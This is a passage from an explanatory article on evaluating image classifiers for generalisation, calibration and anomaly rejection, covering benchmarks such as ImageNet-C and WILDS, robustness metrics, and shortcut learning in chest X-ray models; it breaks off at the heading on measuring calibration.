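# Safety evaluation of deployed vision classifiers by generalisation, calibration and anomaly rejection

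## The three properties and the failure each one guards against

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list. One classifier might sort photographs of the retina by disease, and another might recognise road signs for a car. Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings that developers adjust using example images. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly.

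Test-set accuracy is a limited guide to how a classifier will perform once doctors or drivers depend on it, so researchers also look at three properties that each guard against a different failure. Generalisation means staying accurate on images that differ from the training images but still show the known classes. Calibration means that the classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Anomaly rejection means detecting images outside the classifier's task and withholding a label.

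### From image to label

To a program, an image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives one number, the logit, for each class on the list. Logits can be large or small, positive or negative, which makes them hard to read. A final step, the softmax function, therefore converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

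p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_c is the logit for class c, K is the number of classes, and p_c is the softmax probability of class c. The predicted label is the class with the highest p_c. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) treat this rule as standard in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. A confidence score is any number that ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy, and the most common one is the highest p_c.

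Suppose a retina classifier has three classes (healthy, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma) and an image yields logits of 4, 2 and 1. The softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "healthy" with 84% confidence. Subtracting ten from every logit gives −6, −8 and −9 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A photograph of a shoe may therefore produce weak evidence for all three classes and still be labelled "healthy" with 84% confidence.

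The list also has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier must assign every image to one of its classes. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the highest can't fall below 1/K, which is a third for this classifier and a half for one with two classes. Developers can add a class called "other", but then they need training images for it, and the network learns only the kinds of "other" that they thought to collect.

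Developers train the network on one set of labelled images, then count its errors on a test set they held back. Both sets usually come from a single collection, shuffled and split, so they share the same cameras, hospitals and list of diseases. The test gives a good estimate of how often the classifier will be right on more images from the same source, but no information about images from anywhere else. The test set contains no images from cameras introduced later, and no diseases missing from the list, because every test image has a label from the list.

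*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential research agenda, describes most machine learning systems as coming with a contract that guarantees only that they perform well if the training data and the data in use follow identical distributions. The paper calls this condition "difficult to check and rare in practice". A distribution here means the range of inputs that a source produces and how often it produces each kind. Developers also have plenty of labelled data during training but few or no labels in use, so they cannot simply count the errors as they happen.

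### Two kinds of shift, and the silent failure

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Jaeger and colleagues group these shifts by what happens to the correct label, and illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that distinguishes apes from bears.

An ape of a breed missing from the training photographs should still be labelled "ape". This is an example of covariate shift, a change in how images look that leaves their correct labels among the known classes. Other examples are blur, noise, scans from another hospital's scanner and satellite pictures from another season. A picture of a meerkat is an example of a new-class shift, because neither of the classifier's two labels is correct. The meerkat is a near anomaly because the picture still fits the task of telling animals apart, and only the animal is new. A photograph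 of a house number would be a far anomaly because it has nothing to do with that task.

In the statistical literature, covariate shift has a stricter meaning. It means that p(x), how often each image x turns up, changes while p(y|x), the probability that y is the right label for x, stays the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this assumption very strong and untestable, since nobody observes the labels y in use. The paper also mentions a case that neither kind of shift covers very well, in which the classes change in frequency but not in appearance, as when a screening clinic begins to see sicker patients.

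Even without a shift, a classifier can misclassify an image like those in its training data, because the image lacks the detail needed to classify it or because the network fitted the data poorly. Jaeger and colleagues count these errors as a separate source of failure, and an ordinary test set measures only these.

How much harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone notices it. A silent failure is a wrong output that the system accepts without warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for human inspection. It also reports first-hand experience with speech recognition systems that were trained on clean recordings, did very badly on noisy ones, and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. The danger is greater when the classifier is a safety check. If a robot's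 planner uses a vision system to check that the route is clear, a confident wrong output removes that protection.

A failure is silent when the output is wrong and no warning accompanies it. Silent failures can therefore be avoided either by preventing errors or by detecting the errors that remain. Jaeger and colleagues describe both approaches and treat them as parts of one task.

### What each property does

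Generalisation addresses the first part. A classifier that generalises well labels a retina correctly even when the photograph comes from an unfamiliar camera, so there is no error to catch. When a classifier generalises poorly, its accuracy can fall sharply. In *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) trained a large network in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network correctly labelled 84% of the standard validation photographs, but only 32% of black-and-white sketches of the same classes and 46% of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 of the classes. The correct label was available for every image, and a person would easily recognise most of the objects.

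Calibration affects how far users can trust a classifier's labels, without changing the labels. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains 70% of the times they forecast a 70% chance of rain. They argue that people who supervise a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and that people who cannot tell will defer too much. A clinician is more likely to check a wrong diagnosis given with 55% confidence than the same diagnosis given with 99%, which would probably go straight into the patient's record.

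Generalisation and calibration are not enough when none of the available labels is right. A classifier that generalises better still cannot name a disease that is missing from its list. Calibration also fails, because the classifier is wrong on all of these images and its confidence should therefore be zero, but the highest softmax probability cannot go below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, the classifier gives an unknown disease a label with at least 50% confidence. Anomaly rejection is meant to recognise that the image belongs to none of the known classes and withhold the label. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a detection can trigger a fail-safe procedure and pass the case to a person. They add that a useful detector needs a low rate of false alarms as well as a high rate of catches, since operators who hear too many alarms stop attending to them.

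A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of the images from a new camera, but assigns 60% confidence to every prediction, generalises very well and is badly calibrated. A program can also be perfectly calibrated but otherwise useless. If there are ten equally common classes and the program assigns 10% to each of them without using the image, it will be right one time in ten, which matches its confidence.

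A classifier can reject anomalies well and still be badly calibrated, because detection needs only the order of the confidence scores. Suppose a score reliably ranks foreign images below familiar ones. If all the scores were compressed into the band between 98% and 99% with their order kept, a well-placed threshold would separate the two groups as well as before, but the stated confidences would be meaningless. Jaeger and colleagues make the general point that a score can have zero calibration error and no power to rank individual cases, or the reverse. Good detection does not imply good generalisation either. A filter that catches every picture of a shoe does not help the classifier read a blurred retina. If developers tighten the filter until it also rejects blurred retinas, fewer errors get through, but the classifier no longer handles some of the images it was meant to classify. The right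 boundary is partly a matter of judgement, and Jaeger and colleagues call the notion of an outlier highly subjective when the shift is a covariate one.

In real networks, too, one property can improve without another. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, tested Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Calibration error on a set of small photographs fell from 31.2 to 13.0, but anomaly detection worsened from 77.7 to 71.7 on a scale where 50 is chance. Tu, Deng and Gedeon, in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, found that CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, withstood six of ten kinds of visual variation better than ordinary classifiers but were not consistently better calibrated.

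The three properties depend on one another in an argument that a system is safe. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) sets out one such argument. Developers first establish calibration on the training and test data. When a new image arrives, an anomaly check confirms that its content is similar enough to that data. Only then is it reasonable to assume that the model generalises to the image and that the calibration measured earlier applies to it. This assumption is the weak point, because the network does not always handle a similar-looking image well, and the whole argument depends on the anomaly check being right.

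### An invented example with 1,000 eye images

In this invented but plausible example, a clinic installs a retina classifier that scored 95% on its standard test. Of the 1,000 images it receives over several weeks, 800 resemble the training data, 150 come from a new camera, and 50 show eye conditions that are not among the known classes.

| Images received | Number | Correct | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
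| Resemble the training data | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| From a new camera | 150 | 80% | 30 |
| Show conditions outside the known classes | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| All images | 1,000 | 88% | 120 |

Based on the standard test, the clinic expected 50 errors in 1,000 images, but it gets 120. The test correctly measured 95% accuracy on images like those it used, but such images produce only a third of the errors. The largest group of errors, 50 of the 120, comes from the smallest group of images, which no test set would include if all its labels came from the list.

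Improving each property has a different effect. If only generalisation improved, so that the classifier reached 95% accuracy on the new camera's images too, errors on those images would fall from 30 to 7 or 8, and the total to about 98. The 50 patients with unlisted conditions would not benefit.

Calibration lets the clinic estimate how many errors to expect, although it changes none of the 120 labels. If the classifier's average confidence on the new camera's images is 95%, staff will expect 7 or 8 errors among the 150 and will not look for the other 22. If the average is 80%, they can expect about 30 and arrange for a doctor to review that camera's images until someone retrains the model. To identify which 30 are wrong, staff need more than an accurate average. The scores must also be lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

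Adding an anomaly detector that catches 40 of the 50 images of unlisted conditions and raises a false alarm on 38 of the other 950 (4%) would leave a doctor with 78 images to read by hand, about half of them unnecessarily. But it would keep at least 40 wrong labels out of patients' files, reducing the number of wrong outputs from 120 to 80 or fewer.

Even if the classifier kept its 95% accuracy on both cameras and rejected every unlisted condition, it would still misclassify 47 or 48 of the 950 images of known conditions. The clinic depends on calibrated confidence and human review to catch these ordinary mistakes.

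The result depends on the mix of images. If 5 images showed unlisted conditions instead of 50, with 45 additional familiar images to keep the total the same, the same classifier would produce about 77 wrong outputs. Testing before installation cannot determine which mix a clinic will get.

### How the three came to stand together

The idea behind this grouping predates any name for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included robustness to distributional change among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. The goal was a model that, in an unfamiliar setting, "often performs well" and "knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. Generalisation addresses the first requirement. The second is broader, and the paper listed both anomaly detection and calibration as relevant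 to it. It also proposed an experiment with a speech system that would give well-calibrated results on noisy and accented recordings even where it could not give good ones. The paper discussed image classifiers only briefly. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might wash an office pet with soap because it had never seen one before.

Meanwhile, researchers mostly studied the individual properties separately. In 2017 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax probability as a simple baseline for detecting both errors and out-of-distribution inputs. Guo and colleagues published an influential study of calibration in neural networks the same year, and in 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released standard sets of corrupted images for testing robustness. Some work connected the properties. For example, the PixMix paper cites Ovadia and colleagues' finding that models become markedly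 less calibrated under distribution shift. But researchers studying each property generally used their own metrics and compared their methods with a separate set of competitors. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues counted four separate fields in which researchers claimed to detect a classifier's failures, and identified three closely related methods that nobody had compared with one another.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* brought the three properties back together in 2021, under two headings. Hendrycks and colleagues placed the ability to endure unusual events under "Robustness", which they described as withstanding hazards, and calibration and anomaly detection under "Monitoring", or identifying hazards. Later that year, the PixMix paper scored such properties side by side as a single set of five "safety measures", which also included consistency of predictions and resistance to deliberate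 attack, and examined whether one training method could improve them all. In a 2023 conference paper, Tu and colleagues described three "safety-related properties", the same three discussed here: robustness to visual variation, calibrated uncertainty and detection of foreign inputs.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues call the same three properties facets of safety evaluation. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write of "generalization and safety metrics", as though generalisation concerned usefulness and only the other two concerned safety. That distinction is understandable, because any customer wants accuracy on new images, whether or not lives depend on it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, extends the 2016 idea by pairing each cause of distribution shift with a particular safety problem. It argues that methods for handling a given cause can often serve the matching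 safety goal, and that some methods can be adapted in both directions.

### The case for these three, and what they leave out

The best reason for choosing these three properties is that together they cover every image the classifier might receive. If the right label is on the classifier's list, the classifier should find it, which is generalisation. When it fails to, its stated confidence should give the user reason to doubt the answer, which is calibration. If no label on the list is right, the system should decline to answer, which is anomaly rejection.

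Calibration is the property whose inclusion is most debatable. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a system which only accepts or rejects images by a cut-off needs its scores to be in the right order, but doesn't need them to be true probabilities. Developers can use a validation set to choose a cut-off at which, say, no more than 5% of accepted answers are wrong. This argument is correct for automatic filtering, but it has less force when a doctor reads the score and weighs it against other findings, because the score then needs to be the probability it appears to be. Jaeger and colleagues accept that use too, and ask only that researchers make clear which purpose they have in mind.

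A broader complaint is that the three properties omit resistance to deliberate attack, fairness between groups of people, and explanation of the classifier's answers. The omission dates back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed fairness, security and transparency as related problems outside the five it focused on.

The complaint is strong when it concerns deliberate attack. An adversary can change the label by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in the PixMix study by letting an attacker shift each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Their method improved generalisation, calibration and anomaly detection on the photographs with 100 classes, but it still misclassified 92.9% of the attacked images. A classifier can thus improve on all three properties and still fail on most attacked images. How much this matters depends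 on the use. Few people have a motive to tamper with a retinal scan, whereas people try every day to evade systems that screen images for banned content. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, include adversarial robustness among the five properties that they draw from government guidance and regulation.

The three properties already cover part of fairness. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) observes that distributional shift can show up as racial bias. Suppose the new camera in the invented clinic is at a branch that serves a different neighbourhood. The fall from 95% to 80% then affects one community, which makes it a fairness problem too. Generalisation tests can expose this, but only if developers report results for each group separately, because the overall figure of 88% hides the difference.

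Explanation is harder to fit into the three properties, because none of the three scores shows why a classifier gave its answer. Corso and colleagues describe a check in which researchers cover the polar bear in a photograph to see whether the model still infers an Arctic animal from the snow. A model that relies on snow may score well on every property until it is given a photograph of a polar bear in a zoo. Corso and colleagues list fairness and transparency among regulators' demands but leave both out of their scoring. They treat transparency as the responsibility of the organisation that runs the system.

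Defenders of the trio can grant all of this and reply that the three properties are necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that is fair and explainable is still unsafe if it fails on a new camera. Work in safety engineering supports the view that the properties are not sufficient. Cheng (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argues that anomaly detectors built to do well on performance metrics cannot establish a safety claim, because they lack a rigorous process for specification, design and verification. He calls the classifier the "doer" and the detector the "checker", and the checker needs even more careful engineering than the doer.

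The claim of necessity needs a qualification, because the whole system must meet the requirement and the classifier is only part of it. If a hospital technician checks every photograph before uploading it, the software has less need to detect irrelevant images, such as a photograph of a shoe. But the technician will be little help when a rare retinal disease looks very much like a common one.

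## Measuring generalisation

Researchers measure generalisation by testing a classifier on two sets of images. The familiar set comes from the same source as the training data. The shifted set differs from that source in some way, but its images still belong to the known classes. Accuracy is usually lower on the shifted set. The size of the drop depends on both the kind of shift and the classifier, so a generalisation score means little without a description of the test images.

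### Corrupted, recollected and field images

The easiest way to build a shifted test set is to corrupt an existing one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set, one for each of 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as pixelation. Since the underlying photographs and their labels stay the same, any additional errors must come from the corruption.

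ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on its corruptions, because a network can learn to handle one kind and still fail on others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not generalise to other types. The benchmark also leaves out occlusion, translation and rotation, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. A road-sign classifier could therefore do well on it and still fail when a branch covers part of a sign.

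Another approach is to collect new images of the same classes. Researchers built ImageNet-V2 this way, repeating the procedure that had produced the original ImageNet test set as closely as they could. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on both sets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, and every model was less accurate on the new photographs. People do about equally well on the two sets, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise.

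ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch change much more. They are the sets of renditions and sketches on which the network of Narayanaswamy and colleagues lost so much accuracy. They keep the classes and the outlines of objects, but most of the texture and colour that a network can learn from photographs is gone.

Field tests use shifts that happened without any researcher arranging them. WILDS, which *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes as a collection of 10 real-world datasets, includes three that recur in this literature:

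| Dataset | Task | What differs in the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue in microscope images | A hospital absent from training |
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Cameras at new locations |
| FMoW | Classify satellite images | Later years: 2016 to 2018, after training on 2002 to 2013 |

In each field test, the task stays the same but several conditions change at once. A new camera trap, for example, has its own angle, lighting and background. This makes the tests realistic but their results hard to explain, because nobody can tell from the score which change reduced performance.

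Tests on artificially altered images are easier to run than tests on natural variation, but they don't reliably predict the results. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore evidence of how a classifier handles noise, blur and similar damage, but poor evidence of how it will perform in a new hospital.

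### Turning two accuracies into one score

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on ImageNet-C by its mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide the classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a common yardstick. For corruption c, with E_{s,c} as the error rate at severity s:

CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

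The mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE_c, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Relative accuracy measures how much of its performance a classifier keeps:

relative accuracy = shifted accuracy / familiar accuracy

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare 326 models on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three other restyled sets. The network of Narayanaswamy and colleagues fell from 84% to 32% on sketches, so its relative accuracy there is 0.38. Both accuracies must cover the same classes. ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the network's 46% on that set should be divided by its accuracy on the original images of those 200 classes, which may not be 84%.

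Taori and colleagues object to crediting a classifier with robustness merely because it is accurate. A model that does better on familiar images will usually do better on shifted ones too, even if its designers did nothing about shifts. Their measure, effective robustness, subtracts this expected benefit:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy)

Here β(x) is the expected accuracy on shifted data of an ordinary model whose accuracy on familiar data is x. The researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the results of many ordinary models. A positive value means that the classifier is more accurate on shifted data than predicted.

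Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on familiar images to 75% on shifted ones, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. We can apply all three measures if we assume that the shifted accuracies are averages over the five severities of every corruption, that AlexNet misclassifies 50% of images at every severity of every corruption, and that ordinary models with 80% and 90% accuracy on familiar images reach 70% and 84% on corrupted ones.

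| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corruption error | 25 / 50 = 50% | 24 / 50 = 48% | B |
| Relative accuracy | 75 / 80 = 0.94 | 76 / 90 = 0.84 | A |
| Effective robustness | 75 − 70 = +5 points | 76 − 84 = −8 points | A |

A buyer should still choose B, because it makes fewer errors on both familiar and shifted images, and therefore fewer overall for any mix of the two. A is more interesting to a researcher, because something in its design or training protects it from the loss of accuracy that ordinary models suffer on shifted images. Unlike A's users, B's users will see far more errors than they expect if they know only the 90% figure.

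Relative accuracy and effective robustness agree about this pair, but they can disagree. For example, one model on the assumed line might fall from 80% to 70%, and another from 90% to 84%. Both have an effective robustness of zero, but their relative accuracies are 0.88 and 0.93, so the more accurate model looks more robust by that measure.

The choice of formula can decide what a study concludes. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures imply an average accuracy across the corruptions of about 39% for ResNet-50 and 21% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy, about 51% against 37%, which would count as progress if robustness were measured as a ratio. But it loses slightly more in percentage points, about 37 against 35. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a version of mCE based on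 points lost, on which ResNet-50 scores 105, and concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed in itself.

Effective robustness can also mislead. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist deliberate attacks on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one of the video sets, these networks exceeded their predicted accuracy by 6.7 points on average. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training, because the training had lowered their accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method raise both effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data.

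### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on being able to predict shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy, and this prediction is often very good. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. Both were rescaled with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

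The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% among 162 models on the later satellite images. Training for longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the network's size moved a model along the line but not off it. On shifts like these, the model that does best on familiar images will very probably do best on the shifted ones. However, models are less accurate on the shifted images, and measuring how much less requires labelled images from the shifted source.

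Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which such a line appears. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift moves the clouds' centres closer together by a factor α, multiplies their spread by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. If Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, then for any classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds:

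Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 80% on familiar data becomes about 72%, and 95% becomes about 87.5%. The random push has little effect because, in a very high-dimensional space, it almost certainly points in a direction the classifier does not use. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to whatever the classifier relies on, and that it does not change the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the second assumption by adding noise to small photographs. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation when the noise varied independently from pixel to pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

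On Camelyon17, the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data disappears. Models that correctly classified 95% of tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% at the new hospital. A hospital therefore could not use accuracy on familiar images to choose between these models. The spread remained when each model's results were averaged over ten training runs, and when training started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Strong data augmentation (altering the training images at random) narrowed it.

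Miller and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that many images may come from the same slide or hospital and closely resemble one another, so that a large test set contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. When they imitated this with near-duplicates of ordinary photographs, accuracy on shifted images became more erratic. Another plausible explanation is that models respond differently to the shift, which comes largely from differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. If some models rely on stain colour and others on cell shape, they can do equally well on familiar images and very differently on images from other hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that with noisy data and enough irrelevant features, the relation can even reverse, so that models that do better on familiar images do worse on shifted ones.

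### Pneumonia classifiers that could recognise the hospital

The best-documented medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They used stored images to simulate screening, so no patient's care depended on the results.

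The score was the AUROC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The classifier trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Both scored slightly lower in Indiana than on new images from their own source, but chance could explain the differences. The classifier trained on both sources scored highest, with 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Performance was clearly worse on images from outside the training sources in three of the five comparisons.

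The classifier scored 0.931 on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labelling method was also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia. A classifier that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore score well on the mixture. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave a score of 0.861.

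Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in a corner of the image to show left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

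A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia classifier did so. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
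|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the classifier did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from Indiana. Training had rewarded a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the small differences between neighbouring rows in the last column are unreliable, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is hard to dismiss.

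In the original experiment, though, the pooled classifier lost the most in Indiana but still had the highest score there, at 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the classifiers trained at a single source. The small number of cases makes this ranking uncertain too. Still, the main objection to the pooled classifier is that its home score far overstated its performance in Indiana, and a hospital that rejected it for its large drop might have ended up with a worse classifier.

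### Failures hidden in an average

More recent work on chest X-rays suggests that shortcuts can do harm even when accuracy on the line appears to hold. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Accuracy on familiar and shifted images rose together, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect line.

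The researchers then looked for groups of shifted images on which the relation reversed. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image an adjustable weight and changes the weights step by step until the chosen images show the lowest correlation it can find. It found 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the shifted set, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these images. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, were more common in this group. The remaining images outweighed this group in the average over the whole shifted set.

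The pattern was easier to see in a set of wildlife photographs. The correlation was 0.89 over the whole shifted set, but −0.77 on about 1,000 of the images (16%). Those images showed animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, whereas the others looked more like the training photographs, with bobcats centred in the frame in daylight.

A search through thousands of images for a bad result may find one by luck, and selecting images by model error can distort a test. ImageNet-A, for instance, consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored near chance on it while slightly stronger ones improved steeply. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on others. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that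 most models got wrong showed only a weak one. The reversed group ranged from 6% of a set of object drawings to 77% of the X-rays. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the reversal, but they don't show how often a particular clinic would meet such images.

If reversed groups are common, the usual benchmarks may make models look safer than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many of them leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful, which would explain why ordinary training so often matches or beats methods designed for robustness. The simplest remedy is to report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average, as the satellite test in WILDS does for the region where a model does worst, but this requires knowing the groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes finding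 the training images that don't fit the shortcut by disturbing each image slightly and noting which predictions flip, since predictions for these images turn out to flip more easily. On Waterbirds, a standard test in which the background usually indicates the type of bird, accuracy on the worst group was 57.3% after ordinary training and 80.8% after rebalancing the data with this method, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

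A classifier's performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the set it came from and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later. The periods overlapped, so the passage of time may explain only part of the drop. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examines location and shortcuts separately. It trains models on one British dataset and tests them at hospitals in Leeds and Spain. It also relabels some of the Leeds patients so that other kinds of pneumonia count as positive, which helps to show whether a model detects COVID-19 or pneumonia in general.

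### Generalisation or exposure

All these tests assume that the shifted images are new to the classifier. That was reasonable when developers trained mainly on ImageNet's photographs, but many models now learn first from a much larger collection, often gathered from the web, in a step called pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that such collections cover so many styles that they may contaminate the tests. For example, a model may do well on ImageNet-Sketch because it was pretrained on thousands of sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) finds a similar gap in the rules of a common benchmark, which require an unseen test source but do not address the pretraining data.

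Published results fit this suspicion. Hesse and colleagues found that models trained on images paired with text, typically from very large collections, held up well when the style changed. In tests by Taori and colleagues, larger and more varied training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts. But these results would also appear if varied data taught a network what a dog looks like in general, so they do not distinguish exposure from generalisation.

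Other evidence suggests that exposure alone is not enough. Taori and colleagues compared two networks, both trained using the same 300 million images from a Google collection. One was 1.1 points more accurate on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on familiar ones predicted, and the other was 0.23 points less accurate than predicted. Some models trained on 100 times more data than ImageNet provides gained no robustness. The differences are small, and the tests consist largely of ordinary photographs, so the results are weaker evidence about sketches and cartoons.

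The field tests suggest something similar. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both the satellite and the camera-trap images, but changed the relation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones only for the camera traps. They conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with a camera at a new angle but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. If so, the networks had learned something general about viewpoint, rather than merely having seen the test images' style before.

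Pretraining also makes it less clear which data are familiar to a model. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks, without further training, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on a later reproduction of it. The gap between the two accuracies was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, partly because neither set had an advantage. A web-trained model can likewise have a relative accuracy close to 1 because the two sets are equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to it.

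A company that wants to sort sketches has no reason to mind that its model was trained on sketches. But the score is misleading as evidence that the model will cope with a change its training data did not cover. A direct way to test whether exposure explains the model's advantage is to remove the tested styles from the web collection, retrain the model and measure how much of the advantage remains, though few users could afford this. A clinic can more easily test a model on images from its own new camera that have never been online. A good score on those images is much harder to attribute to exposure.

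## Measuring calibration

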